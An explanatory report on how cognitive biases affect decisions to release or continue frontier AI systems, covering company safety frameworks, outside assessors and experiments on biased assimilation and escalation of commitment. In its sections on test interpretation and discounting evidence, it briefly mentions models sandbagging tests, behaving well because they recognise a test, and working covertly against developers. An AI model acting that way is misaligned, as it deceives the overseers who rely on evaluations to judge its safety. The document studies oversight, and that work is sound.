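# Cognitive bias in decisions to release or continue AI systems, and whether structured review reduces it

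## Who decides on release and continuation, and where judgement enters

AI companies decide whether a new system is safe enough to use, mostly by following procedures they wrote themselves. A release decision determines whether a system becomes available, either inside the company or to the public. A continuation decision determines whether the company keeps training, running or offering a system. Reviewers are the people who assess the evidence for either decision, whether or not they make the final decision. They work from test results that rarely all point the same way, and they usually have some opinion of the system before they start the review. Psychologists have long studied how prior opinions affect the way people interpret evidence. Several other fields try to limit this effect with structured protocols, which fix in advance what reviewers assess, in what order, and when they may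 form an overall judgement. Hardly anyone has studied AI release reviewers directly, so most of the evidence on both the bias and the protocols comes from other settings. How well that evidence applies to AI reviews depends first on who makes the decision and what information reaches that person.

The largest developers describe their procedures in public documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most capable current models). Anthropic published the first and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

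### From test results to a decision

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. When OpenAI wants to release a new model to the public, staff first run automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed one of these thresholds. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how they are interpreted, and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold,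 or ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to get dangerous help from the model.

A model above the High threshold also requires a second file, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes other conditions or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and may decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. According to the advocacy coalition Not For Private Gain (2026), when the attorneys general of California and Delaware let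 OpenAI restructure, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions.

Parts of this procedure are changing. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework because its models were nearing or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 text said the company expected to update the framework before any model reached those thresholds. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

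In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, as 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions at each stage. Internal deployment is itself a serious decision because the model can then reach the internet, the staff's internal messages and OpenAI's source code.

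Rules for continuing training are newer than rules for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework.

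Anthropic reviews risk mainly on a schedule rather than release by release. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and the riskier internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues comment on weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The report and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors,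 receive the decision afterwards.

As an exception, the board and the Trust must approve the report themselves when the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

Version 3 also changed what the two executives have to judge. In the original policy, according to GovAI, Anthropic set capability levels with required protections and committed to pause if it could not put those protections in place in time. Anthropic now asks for a "strong argument" that a risk is under control, and each Risk Report must explain whether the models' benefits justify their risks. Anthropic must still delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The company concedes that, under the new design, people can differ widely on what a good risk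 assessment looks like.

It is harder for outsiders to follow how Google DeepMind gets from test results to a decision. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues gave its framework 12% for risk governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Anthropic's framework got 49% and OpenAI's 35%. Google DeepMind's framework uses more noncommittal wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

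### How much the frameworks pin down

Those percentages come from the most detailed published comparison of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 25% for partial treatment, 75% for thorough treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a commitment such as "we will". The criteria cover risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, with equal weight given to each. One researcher first scored three of these areas and another scored governance, then two others checked all the scores for consistency.

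Overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provisions found among the twelve companies would score 54% overall and 75% on governance, where the median is 20%. The missing governance provisions are therefore feasible for the industry, since a competitor has usually already written them down.

The researchers found that most companies describe go/no-go decisions with phrases like "as appropriate", even for steps as large as a pause in development. It is often unclear who has the final say or a veto, though OpenAI and Anthropic do name who decides. Independent challenge inside the companies is even rarer. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%, and only Anthropic, which scores 75%, describes such a post in detail. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit.

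These scores are for documents, and a company may review its models more or less carefully than it promises in public. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The criteria also cover only whether a process exists on paper, not whether it is any good. SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks it scored, from the Emirati company G42, and the Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of a policy that has since changed considerably. The low scores show how much room most companies have left for reviewers' discretion, but they do not measure how biased any reviewer is.

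### Outside reviewers in late 2026

In September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it presents as part of its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assessor's task. Apollo Research examines whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR looks at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce at gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire at the inner workings of models during training.

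How independent the assessors can be is in dispute. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information but not because a finding is unfavourable. He welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the "employee-level access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale made the same complaint in an NPR report, reposted by HeadTopics as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Von Arx said that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen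 access over time.

Anthropic requires outside review of a Risk Report when the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, a power Anthropic added in April 2026. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They currently receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, after the two executives have approved it, so they can expose a poor judgement but are poorly placed to prevent it. Anthropic says it wants to move the outside review ahead of the board's.

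### Where judgement enters

Choosing which tests to run requires judgement. In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework on the ground that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, so a Capabilities Report no longer has to cover how well a model changes people's minds. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies between 0% and 10% on commitments to look for risks that nobody has thought of. Reviewers can also draw on evidence other than tests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists literature reviews, market analyses, expert consultation and experience with earlier models among the sources for a risk assessment, which leaves plenty of room to choose which evidence to use.

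Interpreting test results also takes judgement. OpenAI treats any one attempt to bring out a model's full ability as a lower bound, because better tools or prompts may later reveal more. A low score can mean that the model is weak, that the testers did not push hard enough, or that the model underperformed on purpose (sandbagging). Even with indicative thresholds, a finding that a model has crossed the line also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

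The criteria themselves contain vague words. A model can reach High in cybersecurity by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research uses a number, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but someone must still judge what the pace would otherwise have been and whether automation plausibly accounts for the change. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies on how well each defines the risk it is willing to accept, and none reached 25%.

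Finally, decision-makers weigh risk against delay. OpenAI's advisory group is to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risk. Anthropic explicitly weighs benefits against risks.

The companies have a fair defence of this looseness, which is that nobody knows in detail what next year's models will do, so a precise rule written too early may test for the wrong thing. Anthropic gives roughly this reason for not specifying its evaluations in advance. Setting a rule early still takes judgement, but people exercise it before they have seen the model's results or have a launch waiting on them, which gives some protection against bias.

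The order of the steps deserves as much attention as the wording. OpenAI's leadership receives a recommendation with its rationale, and Anthropic's executives receive a report that already contains a conclusion about risks and benefits. OpenAI's framework does not require advisory group members to record their own views before discussing the evidence, and Anthropic's list of procedural steps has no such requirement for its executives.

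### The biases at issue

Five terms recur in the research. The examples are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example from a release review |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Seeking, reading and remembering evidence in ways that favour what one already believes | A reviewer who expects a model to be harmless orders more tests of the kind it has always passed |
| Biased assimilation, or assimilation bias | The part of confirmation bias that concerns evidence already in hand: accepting what agrees with one's view and scrutinising what does not | A clean result goes straight into the summary, while a worrying one sets off a search for faults in the test |
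| Motivated reasoning | Reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants | With the launch date public, a manager finds a level of risk acceptable that she would have refused a month earlier |
| Automation bias | Accepting a machine's output and neglecting evidence against it | A reviewer signs off an AI-written digest of test transcripts without opening any that the AI marked harmless |
| Escalation of commitment | Continuing after bad news because of what one has already invested or decided | A team resumes a training run after a containment failure because most of the budget is gone |

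Confirmation bias, which favours what a person expects, is easily confused with motivated reasoning, which favours what a person wants. An engineer may expect her model to fail a cybersecurity test but want it to pass. If the result is ambiguous, confirmation bias inclines her to read it as a failure, and motivated reasoning inclines her to read it as a pass. Inside a company, both biases mostly favour release, because the people who built a model tend to believe it is safe and to want it released. One can therefore seldom tell from a bad decision which bias contributed. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because removing a reviewer's stake in the launch addresses what he wants but may not change what he expects.

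Bias can be hard to diagnose in arguments about marginal risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. That may well be true, but a company with a model to sell would also like it to be true. The extra approval by the board and the Trust applies to this argument, where wishful thinking would be most useful to the company.

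### Two kinds of error

A reviewer can err by helping to release an unsafe system or by helping to hold back a safe one. Holding back a safe system also does harm, because users go without something useful and, if Anthropic's argument holds, less careful developers gain ground. Release under tighter conditions is a middle option, but those conditions can also be too lax or too strict.

Comparing expected losses distinguishes bias from lack of caution. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe, *R* the loss from releasing an unsafe system, and *H* the loss from holding back a safe one. Release has the lower expected loss when *p* × *R* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently when *p* is below *H* / (*H* + *R*). If the loss from an unsafe release would be nineteen times the loss from a needless delay, the cut-off is 1/20, or 5%.

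A more cautious company sets a lower cut-off. Bias can raise or lower the estimate of *p*. A team sure of its own model may estimate 3% when the evidence warrants 10%, and release the model. A reviewer who arrived convinced that the model was dangerous may estimate 8% when the evidence warrants 2%, and block the release.

How often a review procedure stops a release does not show whether it improves judgement, because a company that released nothing would never release an unsafe system, however biased its reviewers. Showing improvement would require counting both the unsafe systems released and the safe systems withheld. The second error is harder to detect, because an unsafe system may cause visible harm once released, while there is seldom a way to confirm that a withheld system was safe.

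## Experiments on how prior belief changes the reading of evidence

Psychologists usually study biased assimilation by giving the same evidence to people who disagree and comparing how each side judges it. In the best-known experiment, from 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its view more convincing. Later researchers have found the same pattern in other groups, including scientists judging research. They have had much less success replicating the experiment's second claim, that mixed evidence makes the two sides' views more extreme. Some theorists also doubt that interpreting the same evidence differently is always a mistake.

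### The capital punishment experiment

Guess and Coppock (2020), two political scientists who repeated the experiment, describe the original procedure. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent views, half of them for capital punishment and half against. Each student read a card giving only the result of one study, then rated on a scale from −8 to 8 how far it had changed their support for capital punishment and their belief that it deters murder. A second card described the study's method and some criticisms of it. The students then rated how well the study had been done and how convincing it was, explained their answers in writing, and rated the change in their views again. They repeated these steps with a study that reached the opposite conclusion. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The experimenters varied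 which method went with which conclusion, so that neither side always had the better design.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing the study that found deterrence was | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing the study that found none was | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Reported change in support for capital punishment after both studies | 1.5 | −1.7 |

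Much of the disagreement appeared only after the students read about the methods. After seeing only the result of the study that found deterrence, opponents of capital punishment reported moving slightly towards it, by 0.4 points. Once they had read about the method and the criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.9 points away from it. Release reviewers work largely with such details, including how testers prompted a model and what may have gone wrong, so they can usually find grounds for an objection.

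Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, ran two experiments on how prior belief affects the way people judge arguments. People spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and judged them weaker as a result. People can therefore raise only sound objections and still reach a biased judgement, because they examined the arguments that supported their beliefs less closely.

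Guess and Coppock found a similar pattern when they gave the 1979 task to 118 people online in 2014. Supporters rated the quality of the study that agreed with them 3.2 points above the other, and opponents 2.8 points. The original gaps were 3.1 and 1.8. But Guess and Coppock point out that people can think poorly of a piece of evidence and still change their minds because of it.

### Scientists as reviewers

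Journal referees are a better model of a safety reviewer than students with no responsibility for the outcome, because referees assess technical evidence in their own field and recommend a decision. In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a manuscript describing an invented experiment to 75 referees of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist psychology. The experiment tested whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Critics of behaviourism said that rewards had this effect, and behaviourists mostly denied it.

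All the referees read the same introduction and methods. One group saw results in which reward did no harm. A second group received the same tables and graph with two labels and their data swapped, so that reward appeared to undermine interest. A third group saw no results and believed that the editor would assess the results separately. Mahoney received 67 reviews and scored the ratings from 0 to 6.

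| | Results favoured behaviourism | Results went against it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodology | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Scientific contribution | 4.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| Recommendation to publish | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an error in the manuscript | 25% | 71.4% | 35.7% |

The last row comes from a typing error. The manuscript described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and reported results for twelve. Three of the 12 referees who liked the results noticed the error, compared with ten of the 14 who did not like them. Those who complained were right to do so, but most of the referees who liked the results did not look closely enough to find the same fault. In a release review, the equivalent would be a flaw in a safety test that nobody discovers because the model passed.

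Two more groups of referees received ambiguous results, which the discussion interpreted as favouring behaviourism for one group and as counting against it for the other. The interpretation made no significant difference, and both groups tended to reject the paper. Referees also agreed with one another far less than they expected. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they predicted 0.72 for their recommendations, but the actual figure was 0.30. Their agreement on methodology was close to zero. Among those who saw clear results, a referee's rating of the method closely tracked their final recommendation (a correlation of 0.94). Mahoney suspected a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences the judgement of every part.

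Mahoney's experiment was limited because the groups were small, he inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they worked for, and he had no comparison group from the opposing camp. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, surveyed practising scientists on both sides of a controversy. They judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. Koehler found the same effect in a laboratory experiment with advanced science students, and its size depended on how strongly the students held their beliefs.

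Expertise does not seem to remove the effect of prior belief. In Doebel and Hassani's *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings* (2023), prior beliefs influenced psychological scientists even more than undergraduates, although only the graduate students and faculty could recognise weak experimental results. Expert reviewers may therefore be better at finding flaws but no less likely to search harder for them when a result contradicts their beliefs.

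Referees can also favour a result for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the subject. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a randomised trial in which 210 referees for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of a paper that differed only in whether the treatment had made a difference. Referees recommended the positive version more often, gave its identical methods higher scores and found fewer errors in it. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later preregistered experiment that also found a preference for positive results, but a modest one. The few earlier experiments of this type had mostly found larger effects, so Mahoney's numbers are probably a poor guide to how strong the bias is in an ordinary review.

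### How an early preference distorts later evidence

Reviewers may come to interpret evidence in a biased way even if they start without a preference. Russo, Medvec and Meloy (1996), in *The distortion of information during decisions*, gave some participants a reason to prefer one of two options before they read about either. These participants interpreted new information in favour of the preferred option. Participants without an initial preference did the same as soon as they began to favour one option. In both cases, the distortion was larger than the distortion people show when justifying a choice they have already made.

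In experiments of this type, people receive information piece by piece and answer two questions after each piece. Russo (2018), in *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion*, gives the example of investors deciding whether to put money into a resort hotel. They first rate how strongly the new piece counts for or against the investment, then state how likely they now think the hotel is to fail. Distortion appears in the first answer, where investors who lean towards the hotel rate the next piece more favourably than it deserves. The distortion is larger when they lean more strongly. If a piece of very bad news turns them against the hotel, they usually start distorting in the other direction.

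The size of the distortion varies. *Assessing the sensitivity of information distortion to four potential influences in studies of risky choice* cites an average of 0.43 points on a nine-point scale for university staff and graduate students choosing between real wines, and 1.37 points for salespeople choosing between hypothetical restaurants. A single distortion of half a point would seldom matter, but each one strengthens the preference that distorts the reading of the next item, so an option's accidental early lead can grow.

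Most of these experiments offer two options, whereas a release reviewer generally has one model to assess. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) extended the research to single options. It proposes that people form an initial assessment of the option, which could then have the same role as the leading option in a two-option choice.

Of the professions studied, auditors are perhaps the most similar to safety reviewers, since their job is to check other people's claims. *Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* found substantial distortion among auditors, although less than among salespeople. Holding people accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review would, reduced the distortion somewhat among salespeople and not at all among auditors. This is discouraging for AI companies, whose procedures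 rely heavily on senior staff reviewing the work of others.

According to Russo, paying people to be accurate made the distortion worse. When experimenters explained the effect and asked participants to estimate their own distortion, the estimates had almost no relation to the measured amounts. Showing all the evidence at once helps somewhat, and Russo describes two other methods that worked better.

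Having people judge what a piece of information is worth before they meet it in a decision brought the distortion close to zero. OpenAI's indicative thresholds do something similar for test scores, though not for the final finding. Disagreement within a group also helped. Groups showed no distortion as long as some members favoured each option, but when everyone leaned the same way, the group distorted information considerably more than individuals do. A review panel whose members all expect a model to be safe may therefore distort the evidence more than a single reviewer would.

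Russo also describes a problem in drug development that AI companies share. Executives have to estimate whether a new drug will succeed, and only the scientists who developed it know enough to advise them. Those scientists are often committed to the drug, so their estimates may be too high.

### Being fair and considering the opposite

In two experiments reported in *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found that leading people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. One experiment dealt with biased assimilation of evidence on social issues, and the other with how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers suspected that people are biased mainly because it does not occur to them that the evidence could have come out the other way. If so, asking reviewers to try harder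 or be fairer would not help much.

The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite, and for others they changed the materials to make the opposite possibility more noticeable. The second method is useful for release reviews because a company can build it into the forms that reviewers fill in. A reviewer who wants to dismiss a worrying result might have to answer, "Would I have objected to this test if the model had passed it?" A reviewer who wants to accept a clean result would answer the same question about a model that had failed.

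Neither experiment involved professional reviewers or a decision with real consequences. A reviewer who carefully considers the opposite may be less biased but still know too little about a test to see what is wrong with it. But the instruction takes little effort to add to a review, and it addresses the failure in Mahoney's experiment, where referees who liked the results did not look for errors.

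### Whether mixed evidence drives people apart

In the 1979 experiment, students who supported or opposed capital punishment read the same two studies, and both groups reported that their views had become stronger. This finding became famous as attitude polarisation, but it relies on the students' own reports of how their views changed. If release reviewers behaved the same way, more testing could increase disagreement within a divided team.

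Researchers who asked participants to report how their own attitudes had changed often found polarisation. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, along with polarisation in reported attitudes to capital punishment. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured attitudes before and after the evidence and calculated the change directly has found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that people do genuinely shift from a moderate to an extreme position after mixed evidence, but infrequently.

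Guess and Coppock mainly object that the 1979 experiment had no control group. Every student read both studies, so nobody could tell how either one had affected their views. The two political scientists randomly assigned 686 participants to read different combinations of studies for and against deterrence. One group repeated the 1979 experiment in its original form, and its self-reported polarisation was two to three times as large as in 1979. But among supporters of capital punishment, each study against deterrence lowered support by 0.33 points, according to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*. Neither side moved away from the evidence, though the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero, including those on opponents, whom a study in favour moved by 0.07 points.

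Guess and Coppock's *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* also reports experiments on the minimum wage and gun control. The gun control experiment included 2,122 Americans and took place shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando. In these experiments too, no group's average view moved against the evidence. An average can hide a few people whose views did, and people who move in the right direction may still move too little. The capital punishment result is compatible with opponents discounting the other side's evidence almost completely.

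Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested whether earlier researchers had chosen topics that people cared too little about. They asked participants for their most deeply held political positions and used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against them. Ordinary counterarguments produced no polarisation and sometimes made people more moderate. Only hostile, insulting arguments strengthened people's original positions. Velez and Liu also cite survey experiments by Coppock in which people moved towards the evidence by about the same amount whatever their initial views.

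For release reviews, then, the more realistic concern is that confident reviewers will revise their beliefs too slowly. Further worrying results will usually bring them closer to the right answer, but how quickly they should revise their beliefs is still an open question.

### How much weight three bad results deserve

Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which to revise a probability after a test result, if one knows the result's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that a model is safe, which means odds of 9 to 1. Three independent tests then each give a warning that is four times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. Each warning divides the odds of safety by four, so the reviewer ends with odds of 9 to 64, a probability of 9/73 or about 12%.

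Now suppose the reviewer finds fault with each test and treats each warning as only twice as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. The odds fall to 9 to 8, a probability of about 53%.

| Warnings so far | Confidence in safety, each ratio taken as four | Confidence in safety, each ratio taken as two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 69% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 69% |
| 3 | 12% | 53% |

The second reviewer has changed her mind considerably and may feel that she has taken the warnings seriously, but she would need six warnings to reach the conclusion that three should have given her. If releasing an unsafe model and withholding a safe one were equally harmful, she would release the model and the first reviewer would withhold it. If an unsafe release were nineteen times worse, the cut-off would be a 5% chance of danger, and both would withhold it. Even at that cut-off, the discount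 could change the decision of a reviewer who started out 99.9% sure that the model was safe. After three warnings, she should put the chance of danger at 6%, but with the discount she would put it at 0.8% and release the model.

### When discounting is rational

The reviewer who ended at 53% may have had good reasons. Some philosophers and psychologists (including Kelly; Jern, Chang and Kemp; and Hahn and Harris) have argued that it can be rational to discount surprising evidence. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* similarly argues that how plausible a scientific claim was beforehand should play an important part in judging research on it. Russo cites observations that research biologists who got an unexpected result tended to suspect an error in data collection before they doubted their hypothesis.

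An invented example shows how far this defence goes. Suppose there is a 75% chance that a test works properly. When it works, it gives a warning for 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When it is broken, it gives a warning half the time for safe and unsafe models alike. Overall, an unsafe model has an 80% chance of triggering a warning and a safe one has a 20% chance, which gives the likelihood ratio of four used above.

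After one warning from the test, a reviewer who was 90% sure that the model was safe should lower her confidence in the test from 75% to 52%. A colleague who was 10% sure should raise his from 75% to 83%. They now disagree about the quality of the test, much as the students did about the studies of capital punishment, but neither has made a mistake. The ratings that Lord, Mahoney and Koehler collected therefore do not alone prove that anyone reasoned badly.

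However, both colleagues should treat the warning as four times as likely if the model is unsafe as if it is safe. Her confidence in safety should fall from 90% to 69%, and his from 10% to under 3%. The ratio of four already allows for the chance that the test is broken. If she cuts it to two because the result surprised her, she counts her prior belief twice, once as her starting point and once to weaken the evidence against it.

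The calculation also depends on the tests being independent. If all three ran on the same software, a fault in it would produce the same result each time. The three warnings together would then be only about five times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, instead of 64 times. A reviewer who started at 90% should then end at 63%, which is higher than the reviewer who halved the weight of every warning, so a reviewer's final number alone does not show whether she was biased.

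Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that two people can evaluate the same evidence without bias and still revise their beliefs in opposite directions, if they disagree about what the evidence means. If a model refuses every dangerous request during testing, one reviewer may take this as a sign of safety. Another may become more worried, suspecting that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Finding out whether the model can recognise a test would be more useful than arguing about which reviewer is biased.

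It can also make sense to check surprising results more closely than expected ones, since nobody has time to check everything. The reviewer should then give the expected results less credit, because they have been checked less. In Mahoney's experiment, the referees who saw favourable results noticed the impossible group sizes least often, yet as a group they gave the methods the highest scores.

### What would show that a discount is an error

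Bayes' rule requires the starting belief and the new evidence to contribute separately to the conclusion. Russo's experiments are stronger evidence of error than the quality ratings because participants judged how much each item counted, and that judgement shifted with whichever option was ahead. A company could check for the same shift by asking reviewers to write down the likelihood ratio for a warning before they see the result and again afterwards. A reviewer who writes four and then two should be able to name something else she learned in between, such as a log showing that the test crashed. The result alone does not justify the change, because she had already considered what it would mean.

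Another check is to compare how much weight the reviewer gives to good and bad news. In the invented test above, a pass is four times as likely if the model is safe, and a warning is four times as likely if it is unsafe, so one of each should cancel out. If she gives the pass its full weight but halves the warning's, her confidence that the model is safe rises from 90% to 95% when it should have stayed at 90%. In real tests, weak testing or sandbagging can also produce a pass, so passes often deserve less weight than warnings, but a reviewer who favours release will tend to give them more.

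A company can also check whether the tests that reviewers blamed were broken. The reviewer who was 90% sure of safety should expect about half of the tests that give her a warning to be faulty. If engineers examine many of these tests and find that nine out of ten worked properly, she has been too sure that the models were safe or too suspicious of the tests.

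## Experiments on continuing a project after bad news

A company reconsidering a system that is already in training or in use has usually spent money on it, told people about it and decided in its favour at least once. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue because of such investments and decisions. Researchers mostly study it with invented business cases, in which they can make stopping the better choice and count how many people continue anyway. They disagree about why people continue. Some think people are defending a decision they made, and others think people keep believing what they believed at the start. The reason affects whether handing the decision to someone else helps.

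### What changes once a project is under way

Money already spent is gone whether or not the project continues, so it should not affect the decision. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a training run and needs another $20 million to finish it. If the finished model would be worth $30 million, after allowing for any harm it might do, the company should finish the run, even though it will lose $70 million overall. If bad news lowers the value to $15 million, the company should stop, because finishing would cost more than the model is worth.

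Continuing can also be right for a system that the company would not release today, because withdrawing a system people rely on may do more harm than never offering it. That raises *H*, the loss from holding back a safe system. The company should hold a system back when the probability of danger is above *H* / (*H* + *R*), where *R* is the loss from an unsafe release. If *H* doubles and *R* stays the same, a cut-off of 5% rises to 2/21, or about 9.5%. A company that estimated the probability of danger at 7% should not release such a system for the first time, but it could reasonably keep running one that people already rely on.

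Public commitment gives decision-makers a personal reason to continue. *Staying the course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found in three experiments with 3,888 participants that people place more trust in decision-makers who escalate their commitment. An executive who abandons a failing project may therefore lose some trust even when abandoning it is best for the company.

### Responsibility for the first decision

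In the classic experiment, reported in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played an executive with money to invest. Some chose which of two product lines, consumer or industrial, would receive extra development funds, while others read that someone else had chosen. All then saw five years of results and divided a new sum between the two lines. Participants gave a failing line far more money if they had chosen it themselves. Staw attributed this to self-justification, in which people invest more in the hope of proving that they were right the first time.

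Later researchers have had mixed results with this experiment. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) repeated it with 365 Polish speakers and found no escalation, as participants gave more money to whichever line looked more promising. Their sample was about 50% larger than Staw's, but they left out a step in which participants responsible for the first choice briefly justified it in writing. That step may matter for AI companies, where a release decision normally comes with a written rationale. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation Bias*, found little evidence of the effect in seven comparisons involving advertising and product design. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), partly supported Staw's result.

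In some experiments, people invest more in a failing choice when they were responsible for making it, but in others they don't. Even when they do, the comparison doesn't show that they invested too much, because the other group may have given up too soon. Experiments on failing products address this problem by using situations where stopping is the better choice.

### Managers with a failing product

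*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) reports an experiment in which senior executives were asked whether to keep or drop a new product that was doing badly. The paper describes a strong bias towards keeping it. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports a similar experiment with MBA students and midlevel managers.

| Participants | Continued with the product |
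|---|---|
| Senior managers in 1997, outside the control condition | 45% to 100%, depending on the condition |
| Senior managers in 1997, control condition | 14 of 41 (34%) |
| Academic experts who saw the financial information for the second decision | 0 of 20 |
| MBA students and managers in 2006, repeat of the control condition | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| MBA students and managers in 2006, main experiment | 68 of 130 (52%) |

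The academics' unanimous answer suggests that the financial case for stopping was clear. But unlike the managers, they were experts and had not assessed the product before its launch, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

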